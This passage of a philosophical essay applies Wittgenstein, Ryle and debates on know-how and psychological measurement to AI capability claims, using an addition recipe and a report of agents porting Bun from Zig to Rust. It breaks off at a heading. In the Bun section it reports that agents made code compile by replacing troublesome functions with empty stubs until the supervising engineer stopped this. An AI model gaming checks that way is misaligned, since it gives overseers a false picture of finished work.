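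Interpreters disagree about what Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following shows. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), reads it as a sceptical argument. In his example, someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke's Wittgenstein concedes that no fact about the person, past or present, proves the sceptic wrong, and holds that we say the person meant addition because their answers agree with the community's. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker replied in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984) that Wittgenstein was exposing a confusion rather than accepting a paradox, and that a practice needs regularity but not necessarily other people.

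The text supports Baker and Hacker's reading of the paradox, since Wittgenstein says in the next paragraph of §201 that it rests on a misunderstanding. Whether a practice must be social is harder to settle. Nearly all his examples involve teachers, customs and institutions. But in §243 he imagines people who speak only in monologue, and whose language an explorer might manage to translate, which suggests that a solitary person with regular habits could follow rules.

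On either reading, a record of correct answers does not by itself show what someone will count as continuing in the same way. The teacher had tested the pupil on the series up to 1000 and had good reason to think he had mastered it. This sort of reasoning nearly always works, because people with the same training do continue in the same way. But the teacher was relying on that fact about people without having tested it.

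### A machine's possible movements

If a record of performance does not settle what the performer will do next, it is natural to look for something inside the performer that does. Wittgenstein examines this temptation in §§193–194 with the example of a machine. Someone who knows how a machine works may feel that all its movements are in it from the start, like objects in a drawer that we only have to take out.

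He traces the feeling to confusing two ways of using a machine, or a drawing of one. We can use the drawing as a symbol. An engineer hands over a diagram of a crank and a piston, and anyone who can read it can derive how the parts move. The movement follows from the diagram with complete certainty because nobody considers that the crank might bend or melt. We can also try to predict what an actual crank will do, and then we do consider those possibilities. We confuse the two uses when we imagine that the steel contains its future movements with the certainty that belongs to the diagram.

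The word "possibility" encourages a mistaken picture of what a machine can do. The possibility of a movement is clearly not the movement itself. It doesn't seem to be just the physical conditions for the movement either, such as some play between a pin and its socket, because experience might show that those conditions were not enough. So people picture it as a kind of shadow of the movement, already present while the machine stands still. Wittgenstein instead looks at how people use the phrase "possibility of movement" about a particular machine. They say, for instance, that experience will show whether this much play gives the pin this possibility of movement, and they don't mean that they will look for a shadow in the machine.

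What is inside a machine still matters on this view. The play between the socket and the pin is real, and a mechanic who measures it can often predict how the pin will move. Wittgenstein denies that the possible movement is something in the machine besides its parts and their arrangement. Someone who says that a machine "has" a certain possibility of movement is right in the ordinary sense, and goes wrong only by asking where in the machine that possibility is located.

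### Measuring and agreement

In the book's best-known remark about measurement, Wittgenstein says the standard metre in Paris, the metal bar that defined the unit, is the one thing nobody can say is or is not a metre long (§50). He adds that he is not crediting the bar with any extraordinary property. It has a special role in measuring with a metre rule. People compare other things with it, so it is part of the means of describing lengths rather than one of the things described.

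Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity*, thinks this must be wrong. The bar had a length like any other bar, and if someone had heated it at the crucial moment it would have been longer than a metre. Defenders of the remark answer that it concerns only what people can do with the bar while it serves as the standard. Laying it against itself tells them nothing. Later history fits this defence quite well. In 1960 an international conference replaced the bar with a standard based on the wavelength of light, and since then a laboratory can find out how many metres long the old bar is. The metal stayed the same, but its job changed. (Wittgenstein brings in the metre only as an illustration, in a discussion of whether the simplest elements of things can be said to exist, so it would be a mistake to treat §50 as a full theory of measurement.)

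Measurement requires fairly constant results as well as a standard. In §242, Wittgenstein distinguishes describing a method of measurement from obtaining and stating its results, but he adds that what we call measuring is partly determined by "a certain constancy in results". His earlier example of a shop weighing cheese shows this most clearly (§142). If lumps of cheese often grew or shrank suddenly for no obvious reason, weighing them to set the price would lose its point, even if the balance were as well made as before and the rules for reading it were the same.

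Wittgenstein rejects the view, which some readers attribute to him, that the truth about lengths and weights is whatever a community agrees on. He raises it as an objection to himself in §241 and answers that people say things that are true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. He calls this agreement in "form of life" rather than in opinions. On this view, a whole town could be wrong about the length of its bridge. But if the townspeople regularly got different results with the same tape and could find no reason for it, it would be unclear what being right or wrong about the length would mean. How much relativism this leaves is still disputed, since another community could have other standards and purposes in measuring.

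### Ryle on knowing how

Gilbert Ryle reached a similar view of ability by attacking a picture of the mind that he blamed on Descartes, in which events in a person's private inner life cause the body's public movements. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) calls this picture the dogma of the ghost in the machine. He compares its followers to a visitor who has seen the colleges, libraries and laboratories of Oxford and then asks where the university is. The visitor thinks the university is another building, when it is the way everything he has seen is organized. Ryle thinks people make the same sort of mistake when they watch someone play chess well and suppose that the skill must be a second, hidden performance behind the moves.

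Ryle distinguishes knowing that something is true, such as that Paris is in France, from knowing how to do something, such as tie a reef knot. His opponents, later called intellectualists, explain knowing how in terms of knowing that. They hold that a person acts intelligently by first considering a truth about how to act and then applying it. Ryle objects, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, that people can also consider a truth well or badly. A chess player may recall the wrong maxim, or the right one at the wrong moment. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering a truth, nobody could begin to act intelligently.

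Ryle also gave a positive account, in terms of dispositions. When a stone hits a window and the glass shatters, one explanation is that the stone hit the glass, which reports the event that caused the break. Another is that the glass was brittle, which does not report a second event. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle argues that to call the glass brittle is to state something like a law about it: if anything struck or twisted it sharply, it would fly into fragments rather than stretch or dissolve.

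Ryle calls such a statement an "inference ticket" because it entitles whoever knows it to infer one fact from another. If I know that a glass is brittle and that a stone hit it, I may infer that it broke, and I may explain the break by the blow. The statement does not describe anything that happens between the blow and the break. Similarly, someone who knows that a colleague speaks good French may infer that she will understand a French telegram and get the point of a joke in a French film, without supposing that any French is going through her mind at the moment.

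A skill shows in many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows in only one. To find out whether a marksman hit the bull's-eye by luck, Ryle says, we would want to see more shots, but we would also consider his allowance for the wind, his excuses for a miss and the advice he gives the man beside him. Ryle thinks that a modest number of varied performances is usually enough to tell, and that no single one is the mark of knowing how to shoot. He also distinguishes skills from habits. Drill produces habits, in which each performance copies the last, while training produces people who can correct their mistakes and cope with new situations. This counts against equating the marksman's hit rate with his skill, although Ryle would hardly deny that the hit rate is good evidence of it.

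The weak point of the account is that a licence to infer needs something to justify it. D. M. Armstrong and other later philosophers pressed this objection. A brittle pane of glass and a toughened one surely differ even if nobody ever strikes them, and the difference lies in the structure of the glass, not in what anyone may infer. Ryle can answer that the structure explains why the licence is good but is not what the word "brittle" means, since people used the word correctly for centuries before they knew anything about the structure of glass.

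### Knowing a way to do it

For half a century most philosophers accepted Ryle's view. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, revived the opposing view with an argument from grammar. If Sam knows where to see a film, Sam knows an answer to the question of where one can see it, for instance that it is showing at a certain cinema. "Knows when" and "knows why" work in the same way, and they saw no reason to treat "knows how" differently. On their view, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way, w, that she knows is a way for her to ride one. She need not be able to put w into words, and may only be able to think of it as "this way".

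They also answered Ryle's regress, with an argument taken from Carl Ginet. When I leave a room, I turn the knob and push, using my knowledge that this opens the door without first bringing that fact to mind. If knowledge of facts can guide action without a separate act of considering them, the regress never starts. This is convincing against the version of intellectualism that Ryle attacked. But it leaves his main question open, since it is unclear how knowing a fact differs, in such a case, from having a certain skill with doors.

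An obvious problem is that knowledge of a way is too easy to get. Hannah can't ride a bicycle, but she watches John do it, and he tells her truthfully that this is a way for her to ride. She now knows that this is a way for her to ride, but she still falls off. Stanley and Williamson reply that she has to think of the way under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Barker (2024), in *Knowing How and Being Able*, explains the idea through their example of a man who sees someone in a mirror with burning trousers and doesn't realize it is himself. He believes that that man's trousers are on fire, but not that his own are, though they are the same trousers. Similarly, Hannah has the right fact in mind but isn't thinking of it in the right way.

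Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that the device doesn't solve the problem, because it still seems possible to know any given fact about swimming without knowing how to swim. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, holds more bluntly that the arguments for the proposal give nobody a reason to take it seriously. The most awkward point for the proposal's defenders is their own admission that thinking of a way in this practical manner involves having certain complex dispositions. If so, their account still relies heavily on dispositions, as Ryle's did, and the two sides differ less than they seem to.

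The disagreement is sharpest over people who know how to do something but can't do it. Stanley and Williamson mention a ski instructor who knows how to perform a difficult stunt but can't perform it. John Bengson and Marc Moffett later developed the example. Their instructor, Pat, has taught ski stunts for twenty years, and some of his students have competed at the Olympics, but he has never been able to do the stunts himself. Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright presented the case to 190 people, and 81% judged both that Pat knows how to do the stunts and that he can't do them. If this majority is right, knowing how is not an ability.

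Barker replies that the case doesn't fit Stanley and Williamson's theory either. On their own account, "Pat knows how to do the stunt" can mean that he knows how he ought to do it, how one ought to do it, how he could do it, or how one could do it. Their theory concerns how he could do it. But the sentence sounds true of Pat because he knows how one could do it, or how his students could. If his skis are broken, he may know a way to do it himself, but he also still has the ability. If he has severe arthritis, there may be no way for him to do the stunt, in which case he can't know one. At most he knows how he could have done it with healthy joints. Barker concludes that both sides should accept that know-how, in the sense they are arguing about, requires ability.

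In a variant of the case, the instructor performed the jump for years but can no longer do it. Ryle's followers have less trouble with her than with Pat. Some require only that a person once had the ability, which she did. Others say that she would still succeed if her knees were sound. For Stanley and Williamson, she is nearly as difficult a case as Pat, because the way she knows to do the jump is no longer a way for her to do it. I think the natural description is that she has kept the technique but lost the strength to carry it out. She can still teach it, spot a student's error from the take-off and say how to correct it. Her word that there is a way to do the jump is as reliable as ever, although it is poor evidence that she will land it tomorrow.

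Philosophers still disagree about know-how. Williams (2008), in *Propositional knowledge and know-how*, thinks that it sometimes consists in knowledge of facts and sometimes doesn't. Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, describes Stanley and Williamson's account as highly contested, with alternatives on both sides. "Knows how" may cover having a description of a way to do something, a practical grasp of that way, the bodily means to carry it out, or any mixture of the three.

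### Maraun's argument about psychological measurement

Most of this philosophy concerns what people mean when they say that someone can do something. In 1998 the psychologist Michael Maraun applied it to testing in *Measurement as a Normative Practice*. Michell had complained that nobody had checked whether mental attributes are quantities, an omission that a suitable experiment might in principle correct. Maraun thinks there is an earlier problem that no experiment could solve.

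1. Measuring is an activity with rules. If someone doubts that I have measured the length of a table, I defend myself by describing how I used the tape. I don't defend myself by showing that my readings correlate with the table's weight or price.
2. These rules belong to the concept. Nobody discovered by experiment that laying a tape along an edge is a way to measure length, because any experiment on length would already rely on some such rule.
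3. Everyday psychological concepts, such as intelligence or shyness, have rules of use, but not rules for measuring. People call a child clever because of what she says and does in all sorts of circumstances, and nothing in that practice provides a unit or a procedure for finding an amount.
4. So when psychologists ask whether a test really measures intelligence, there is no rule that could make the answer yes. Correlations and factor analyses are results, and results cannot supply a rule that the concept lacks.

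Maraun contrasts psychologists, who took over ordinary words with long and complicated histories, with physicists, who work largely with technical concepts they built for the purpose. He could also appeal to the last page of the *Philosophical Investigations*, where Wittgenstein writes that psychology has experimental methods and conceptual confusion, and that its methods do not address its problems.

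The argument is strongest against treating correlations as proof of measurement. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates well with reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. However strong the correlation, measuring a child's feet would not be a reading test. When a psychologist says that a questionnaire measures shyness because its scores correlate with other questionnaires and with how often people go to parties, it is reasonable to ask how this evidence is better than the correlation between shoe size and reading ability.

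### Replies to Maraun

Jost and Gustafson (1998), in *Wittgenstein Problem and the Methods of Psychology*, put Maraun in a tradition that uses Wittgenstein to attack scientific psychology. They answer, in the words of their subtitle, that grammar depends on facts. Passages in the *Investigations* support them. The rules for weighing cheese are worth having only because lumps of cheese rarely grow or shrink suddenly, and near the end of the book Wittgenstein says that imagining certain very general facts of nature to be different can help us understand how people might form different concepts. If facts bear on which rules are worth having, then data about people may bear on whether to adopt a rule for measuring shyness.

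Maraun can answer from the same passage, where Wittgenstein says he isn't doing natural science and isn't interested in what causes people to form their concepts. A fact can give people a reason to adopt a rule without showing that they were already following it. Data can therefore show that a new rule would be useful, but not that a test was already measuring intelligence in the everyday sense. So Jost and Gustafson's reply weakens the fourth step without removing it.

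Scientists often adopt new measuring rules. The words "hot" and "cold" came with no unit or procedure, but that didn't prevent scientists from developing thermometers. Philosophers had argued about a psychological case well before Maraun wrote. Norman Malcolm, a student of Wittgenstein's, claimed in *Dreaming* (1959) that researchers who timed dreams by sleepers' rapid eye movements had introduced a new concept, because the ordinary concept of dreaming depends on what people report when they wake. Hilary Putnam answered in *Dreaming and 'Depth Grammar'* (1962) that scientists regularly find better ways to detect something without changing what its name means.

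A defender of Maraun can rightly say that temperature is a new concept, because a thermometer doesn't measure how cold things feel. On a cold morning an iron railing feels colder than a wooden fence at the same temperature. The change did little harm, because people could use the new concept for most of what they had used the old one for, and with better results. They can use temperature to predict when water will freeze and whether soup will burn their tongues, and it even helps explain why the railing feels colder. Whether a new rule for "intelligence" would be equally welcome depends on how many of the old word's uses it covered, and a test that only predicted scores on other tests would cover few of them.

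Maraun's third step is also too sweeping, because some ordinary talk about the mind involves counting. People say that a child knows fifty words or can remember a seven-digit number, and they know how to check. These claims are about what someone can do, and they already contain something to count, unlike "shy" and "wise".

### Whether the argument applies to "capability"

In AI evaluation, "capability" is partly a technical term. If testers define it by a stated evaluation protocol, as *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* does, they have made a measuring rule, and Maraun's third step is false of their concept. He has little ground to object, since he thinks physics succeeded in this way. In Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet serves as a metre bar. Its value helps to fix the scale, so reporting that value as a finding about the model would be a misunderstanding.

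A stipulated rule still has to produce results steady enough to be useful. In Wittgenstein's example, cheese changes weight on the scales for no obvious reason. GPT-3.5's accuracy at addition also changed, rising sharply when Singh and Strouse put commas in the numbers, but here the reason is known, and testers can add the number format to the stated conditions. If scores kept shifting and nobody could find out why, the problem would be more serious, and rewriting the definition would not fix it.

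The argument applies again when people restate a result about the technical term in everyday words. A laboratory may define "reasoning capability" as the score on a certain set of puzzles, in which case it has measured reasoning capability by definition. If it then announces that the system reasons better than most graduates, it is using "reasons" in the ordinary sense, and the definition does not justify that claim. The laboratory would need to defend the link between the puzzles and ordinary reasoning separately, and a high correlation with other sets of puzzles would support that link no better than a similar correlation did for shyness.

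Adding is a much easier case because the ordinary meaning of the word includes an agreed check. Wittgenstein remarks that mathematicians don't come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule (§240), and neither do people marking sums. A tester who counts correct totals applies the same standard as shopkeepers and schoolteachers. Many practical tasks also have an agreed check, such as getting a program to pass its tests or a parcel to the right address. There is less agreement on how to check whether a report is good or advice is sound, where the best judges rely on the kind of experience that Wittgenstein distinguished from technique.

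Even with sums, we count successes, but being able to add ordinarily means more than having a certain success rate. A teacher says that a child can add when she gets sums right often enough, in enough different forms, and can usually correct a mistake when someone points it out. With plain digits, GPT-3.5 usually added correctly but nearly always failed when the total had more digits than the numbers being added. A teacher who saw that pattern in a child's work would say that the child hadn't yet learnt what to do when the total runs into a new column, and would show her how, rather than average the results into a single mark.

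## Capability claims read as descriptions of techniques

On the technique reading, a claim that an AI system can add means that the system's users have a technique they can teach to others, much as a teacher can show a child how to carry when adding.

Nobody seems to have published a full statement of this reading for AI. The closest is a thread that the mathematician Terence Tao posted on Mastodon in July 2025, shortly after the International Mathematical Olympiad. Tao warned against viewing AI capability as "a singular quantity", because it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and help a tool gets and with how people report the results. Olympiad scores, for example, would be hard to interpret without knowing that students work alone with pen and paper for four and a half hours on each of two days, with no help from their team leader, who is often a professional mathematician.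 But Tao still describes an amount that changes with the conditions, which a careful supporter of the measurement reading could accept. The philosophical account by Harding and Sharadin, which Carro and colleagues cite, takes another view, that a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. The account that follows therefore combines Tao's point with work on what a success costs, an engineer's report of one very large job and a study of how people get results from AI in practice.

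### The full form of a technique claim

A complete technique claim has this form: a person with skill K gets result T by using system S in way W, with tools and budget B, as check C shows. Everyday claims usually include only S and T.

S has to be a particular version, since companies change their products without changing the names. W is the set of instructions, including what to do when something goes wrong, and sometimes it has to give the exact words. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that small changes in a question, such as replacing "not important" with "unimportant", can dramatically change the distribution of a model's answers.

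B covers money, time, tools and the number of attempts. If B is large enough, a claim can be true but of no use to anyone. METR (2026), in a note on ways to measure an agent's ability, says that spending should ideally include every cost of the job, such as running experiments, as well as the model or a person's time.

K is easy to overlook because the people who write down a technique usually have the skill already. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that what a system does when instructed depends in practice on the user's skill. That skill includes knowledge of the subject. For example, someone who can't follow a proof can't use a technique whose last step is checking the proof.

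T should describe a class of results, such as the total of any two eight-digit numbers, because a way of getting one particular total is hardly worth teaching. C is how the user checks that the result is correct, and the system's assurance doesn't count. Some checks are automatic, while others need an expert. Epoch AI cites the 2025 Olympiad, where official graders marked AI solutions, as an early example of an expert check.

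The parts of a technique can compensate for one another. A better system may work with shorter instructions and a less skilled user, and a larger budget can make up for a clumsy method because it allows more attempts. Several different technique claims about the same system and task may therefore be true.

### A recipe for addition

Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it sometimes skipped the program or miscopied its answer. A recipe can guard against both:

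1. Open a version of the model that can run code.
2. Type "Write and run a program that adds 47382915 and 86250347, and show its output."
3. If no program output appears, ask again.
4. Copy the total, 133633262, from the program's output and ignore the model's own sentence about it.

Someone without a calculator, who might need the model for this sum, can check its total with a pencil. The two numbers begin with 47 and 86, which add up to 133, so the total must begin with 133 or 134. A second check uses the remainder after dividing by nine, which is the same for a number as for the sum of its digits. The digits of the two numbers add up to 39 and 35, which leave remainders of 3 and 8. Those add up to 11, which leaves 2. The digits of the total add up to 29, which also leaves 2.

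Each half of this check catches errors that the other misses. A missed carry changes the total by a 1 followed by zeros, which always leaves a remainder of 1, so the second half detects it. Moving a number one place to the left multiplies it by ten, which doesn't affect its remainder but changes the first digits of the total. These were the main kinds of error in Bie and colleagues' tests. A total with two digits swapped in the middle would still pass.

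### Testing a technique claim

People test a technique claim by carrying out the technique. In a fair test, someone with skill K and no more, preferably not the inventor, follows the instructions on new cases, because an inventor working on familiar examples may supply steps that the instructions leave out.

The claim fails if the technique doesn't work for other people. The company Irregular tests how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. Its *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that an unsophisticated attacker who can't rebuild the testers' harness will pay more for each success than the testers did. A technique may also fail on cases the testers didn't try. For example, a tester would have thought typing plain digits into GPT-3.5 was a sound way to add numbers if they had never tried a sum whose total had one more digit than the numbers being added.

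A defender of the claim can blame any failure on the user's lack of skill, which makes the claim impossible to disprove. The remedy is to specify K before the trial in terms that someone can confirm independently, such as "five years of writing Rust" rather than "enough skill to make it work."

### What success rates add

A user needs a success rate to know how many attempts to pay for. Irregular recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes. In one of its challenges, involving incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or about $224 per success. Irregular argues that such a challenge should count as practically solved. This seems right for an attacker who can keep trying without consequences, although an unlucky one could spend much more than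 the average. An attacker would need about 175 independent runs, costing nearly $670, for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The success rate also determines how accurate the check has to be. Suppose the check wrongly passes 1% of bad results. If the system succeeds on 75% of attempts, about 99.7% of the results that pass are correct. If it succeeds on 1.7%, only about 63% are, because there are many more bad results to let through. Repeated attempts help an attacker, who can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, much more than someone who asks the same medical question many times and usually can't tell which answer is right.

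### The port of Bun

Bun is a tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so were causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic.

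The report is long and specific. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called it a detailed description of extremely sophisticated engineering with agents, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* retold it as a series of numbered steps. In outline, Sumner did the following:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. The model wrote up the discussion as a porting guide, and agents made a table of how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
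2. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. For each file in the trial, one agent translated, two more looked for mistakes and another made the corrections. The reviewing agents did not see the translator's reasoning, and their instructions told them to assume that the code was wrong.
3. None of the new code worked at first. Agents went through about 16,000 compiler errors, one component at a time.
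4. They got Bun's commands running and then fixed failures in its existing tests until every test passed on six platforms. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands himself and adopted the new version.

All this took about 50 workflows, which are loops of work, review and correction that run without a person starting each step. Up to 64 agents ran at once. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost around $165,000.

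Sumner also describes what went wrong. Agents interfered with one another's files until he banned the commands responsible. When he asked them to get the components to compile, some replaced the troublesome functions with empty stubs. He then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. These details are useful because anyone who tries the same thing will probably have similar problems.

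The addition recipe and the port have very different contents but fit the same form.

| Part | Addition | The port of Bun |
|---|---|---|
| System (S) | Gemini 2.5 Pro with code | Claude Fable 5, pre-release, in the Claude Code programming tool |
| Way (W) | Ask for a program and copy its output | Translate file by file with separate reviewers, then fix errors and failed tests |
| Tools and budget (B) | One or two requests | 11 days, up to 64 agents, about $165,000 |
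| Skill (K) | Copying numbers and adding digits | Having written Bun and ported software before |
| Result (T) | The total of two eight-digit numbers | A Rust version that behaves like the Zig one |
| Check (C) | First digits and remainders | Bun's existing tests, with over a million individual checks |

The port was checked unusually well because Bun's tests are written in a language that both versions can run. The same tests could be used on the old code and the new, and Sumner says that nobody deleted or skipped any of them. The port still introduced 19 known new faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that carried out a step and confirmed its result. The Rust line looked almost the same, but the compiler leaves such lines out of finished versions, so the step no longer happened. Willison later found the number of the unreleased Rust version inside his own copy of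 Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the product already uses the port but doesn't show how likely anyone else is to repeat the result.

Sumner's report leaves much of that second matter open. It paraphrases one long instruction and does not include the full text of the 50 workflows. Sumner reports monitoring the work on most days, but not for how many hours or how often he prevented a serious mistake. Nobody ran the port with one reviewing agent instead of two, or with a cheaper model, so it is unclear which parts of the method were necessary. The $165,000 figure excludes Sumner's time, the computer and the work after the new version was adopted. He also only estimated that three experienced engineers would have needed about a year, although he knows the program better than almost anyone. Someone porting a program with poor tests would lack the check that most of the method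 depends on.

### Whether a single success is luck

The port succeeded once, and that may have been luck. In another post, Tao warns of a strong bias in what people report about AI. People who try a tool on an open problem and fail have little reason to say so, and when they do, their reports spread less widely. If 20 teams each attempt a project with a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a success to report.

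Small samples have the same problem even if testers report every failure. In another Irregular challenge, the success rate was 4.16% and the expected cost was $965. That rate could have come from one success in 24 runs. If it did, the usual 95% interval for the true rate is about 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be from about $190 to $38,000.

The port is better evidence for the method than a single lucky run would be, because Sumner used the same kind of loop on hundreds of files and thousands of errors. When he changed an instruction, he could see a particular kind of mistake stop. Ryle wanted this sort of evidence about the marksman. But the repetitions all involved one program and one supervisor, so they are good evidence that the method works on Bun but weak evidence that it works elsewhere. A second port, by a different team on a different program, would add more than further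 detail about the first.

### Whose technique it is when an agent acts alone

Calling a capability a technique seems to credit the user with work that agents increasingly do for themselves. In the port of Bun, Sumner and the agents divided the work. Sumner decided to translate everything at once, keep the old structure and separate writing from reviewing, and he stresses that he did not just type "Rewrite Bun in Rust" and hope for the best. The agents wrote many of the loops and decided how to fix each error.

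Suppose a later system needs only that sentence. The full form still applies, though W is now one line and K is almost nothing, and the claim is still true or false in the same way. But W no longer explains how the job gets done. The user's technique for getting a port is to ask for one and run the tests, while any method for porting belongs to the agent.

The definition of a technique does not require a human to carry it out. An agent has a technique if it approaches similar jobs in similar ways, corrects departures from its approach, and can write the approach down so that another agent or a person can follow it. The agents on the Bun port did some of this when they wrote a guide and a table that other agents then used. An agent that reaches the goal by a different route each time, none of which anyone can reproduce, has only a success rate.

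The agents got the code to compile by using empty stubs, which Sumner hadn't thought to rule out, much as Wittgenstein's pupil writes 1004 after 1000. Sumner noticed and corrected the agents, but an agent working alone has a dependable method only if it would catch such departures from what was intended itself.

Whether the user or the agent has the method also affects whether it outlasts the model and who can use it. If the user has it, it has a fair chance of carrying over to a rival model. If the agent has it, it may disappear when the company withdraws the model, but until then anyone with access and enough money can use it. For a harmful task, this second case is more worrying because the task no longer requires an expert.

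This form describes how a person gets a result, so it doesn't fit something an agent does that nobody asked for. Replacing the person with the agent in the description would make the claim about what the agent tends to do when left to itself, which is hard to express well as a recipe.

### Comparing systems without a quantity of ability

Comparisons are harder to explain on the technique reading, because "better" seems to require an amount of something. Sometimes a ranking is enough. If one system gives the same result as another, confirmed by an equally good check, for less money and with less skill, the technique that uses it is better and no common scale is needed. Usually, though, one technique is cheaper and the other needs less skill or fails less often.

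At that point the comparison does need quantities, but they need not measure ability. Suppose one technique costs $0.50 an attempt and works 5% of the time, while another costs $10 an attempt and works half the time. The first costs $10 per success and the second $20. If somebody has to pay $2 to check each attempt, the costs per success become $50 and $24, so the second technique is now cheaper even though neither model has changed. The dollars and the successes are on ratio scales, but they describe the whole arrangement, including the person who checks the attempts.

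METR plots each agent's score against the amount spent. One can compare two agents by their scores at a fixed cost or by their costs at a fixed score, and if the curves cross, which agent is better depends on the cost or score chosen. METR thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets and people do better on large ones. A claim that agents are better or worse than people at such a task is therefore incomplete without a budget.

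Whether a method is fair also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* objects that models often write several solutions and submit only the one they grade highest, as if several students had worked separately and submitted the best answer. This is a serious objection in a contest against individual students, but for someone who needs a proof, choosing the best of several attempts is part of W, and the extra attempts belong in B.

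### Grill's situated accomplishments

Gabriel Grill, in *Constructing Capabilities* (2024), also rejects the idea that a capability is a simple amount inside a model. Grill studied public material such as news reports and social media posts, along with research on testing, and calls capabilities "contested constructions" because companies choose and publicise the tests that make their products look good. For instance, Google presented a model's 90% score on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects as its "general" capability. Capabilities are also "situated accomplishments", which people and technology bring about together in a particular setting.

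Grill gives the example of a ChatGPT user who correctly identified an illness that doctors had been unable to diagnose. Grill attributes the diagnosis to a network that included the user, other people whose posts had shown what to type, the people who wrote the model's training text, and the low-paid workers who rated its answers. Grill warns that such accomplishments "may not translate", since the same product may give worthless advice for other symptoms and another prompt.

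On the technique reading, as in Grill's account, the model alone did not produce the result. Grill studies who and what made the accomplishment possible on a particular occasion. A technique has to work on other occasions, so the technique claim replaces the particular user with anyone who has skill K and treats the work of the writers and raters as already built into S. If a result doesn't carry over to other people and other cases, the technique claim is false, though Grill still has an accomplishment to study. The technique reading also leaves out the raters' pay and conditions, which are a central part of Grill's subject.

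Tests reflect the standards of whoever makes them, so Grill suggests calling a score "test agreement" instead of "accuracy". A technique claim has the same weakness, because somebody has to decide what counts as T and which check is good enough. In the port of Bun, the person who reported success also chose the test suite as the standard, and his employer sells the model. The suite was demanding and existed before the port, which removes much of the worry, but the conflict of interest would matter a great deal if the result were harder to check.

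Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, examine what capability claims do for the companies that make them, leaving aside whether the claims are true. They studied marketing by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, where "poetry" and "understanding cancer risk" can appear in one list as examples of what a model is for. They argue that such lists make very different human activities look interchangeable, in line with a longer habit of dividing people into marketable skills. Read as a technique claim, "understanding cancer risk" states only a result, not who is doing the understanding or how they would know if they were wrong. Zhang and colleagues would not expect much from adding these details, since they think the claims get their power from economic conditions, which a more exact description would not change.

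## Capability claims read as conditionals and dispositions

A technique claim means that some way of using a system gets a result. Philosophers of language analyze the word "can" in a similar way, though their work started with people rather than machines. Two recent accounts of AI capability draw on that work. One treats a capability claim as a conditional about what a model would do if it tried. The other treats a capability as a disposition, like fragility, that testers can measure by making a task harder in steps.

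### Trying and succeeding

The simplest analysis, which goes back at least to G. E. Moore, is that a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. On this analysis, someone sitting in an armchair can swim because she would swim if she got into the water and tried.

J. L. Austin objected in *Ifs and Cans* (1956) with the case of a golfer who misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. If "I could have holed it" meant "I would have holed it if I had tried", the miss would prove him wrong, because he did try. He means that he could have holed the putt in the conditions as they were, not that he would have holed it on a smoother green.

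A common answer is that people use "can" for two sorts of claim. A specific claim concerns one occasion, such as this putt, while a generic claim concerns putts of this kind. If the golfer holes nearly all such putts, the generic claim is true and one miss hardly counts against it. Philosophers of free will still disagree about whether he could have holed the particular putt he missed. Most capability claims about AI are generic. Someone who says that a model can add eight-digit numbers expects it to get an occasional sum wrong. "Would succeed if it tried" then has to mean "would usually succeed", and someone has to specify how often.

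The simple analysis also fails when trying to do something prevents a person from doing it. A nervous dancer may dance well until she tries to dance, and then she flails. She can dance, but it's false that she would if she tried. Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan (2017) address such cases in *Agentive Modals*. On their analysis, a person can do something if she would do it if she tried to do some action that is practically available to her. For example, the dancer can dance if she would dance well by trying to follow her partner.

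On this analysis, an ability claim means that some way of acting would bring success, just as a technique claim means that some way of using a system would. The main difficulty for both is deciding which ways count as available. Suppose a safe has a four-digit code. Anyone can type four digits, and one of the 10,000 possible entries opens the door. If typing the right code counts as available to a person who doesn't know it, everyone can open the safe. Likewise, someone could give a language model a prompt that contains the answer and asks the model to repeat it. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan need "practically available" to exclude such cases, and the full form of a technique claim excludes them by stating the user's skill, the instructions and the budget.

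However, the two kinds of claim are about different subjects. The dancer performs the action that makes her dance, whereas a model responds to an action by its user. So a technique claim is, strictly speaking, about what someone can do with the model, and it may be true when the corresponding claim about the model is false. For example, an inexperienced programmer might produce a working virus with a model's help even if the model couldn't produce one alone.

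### A conditional analysis for models

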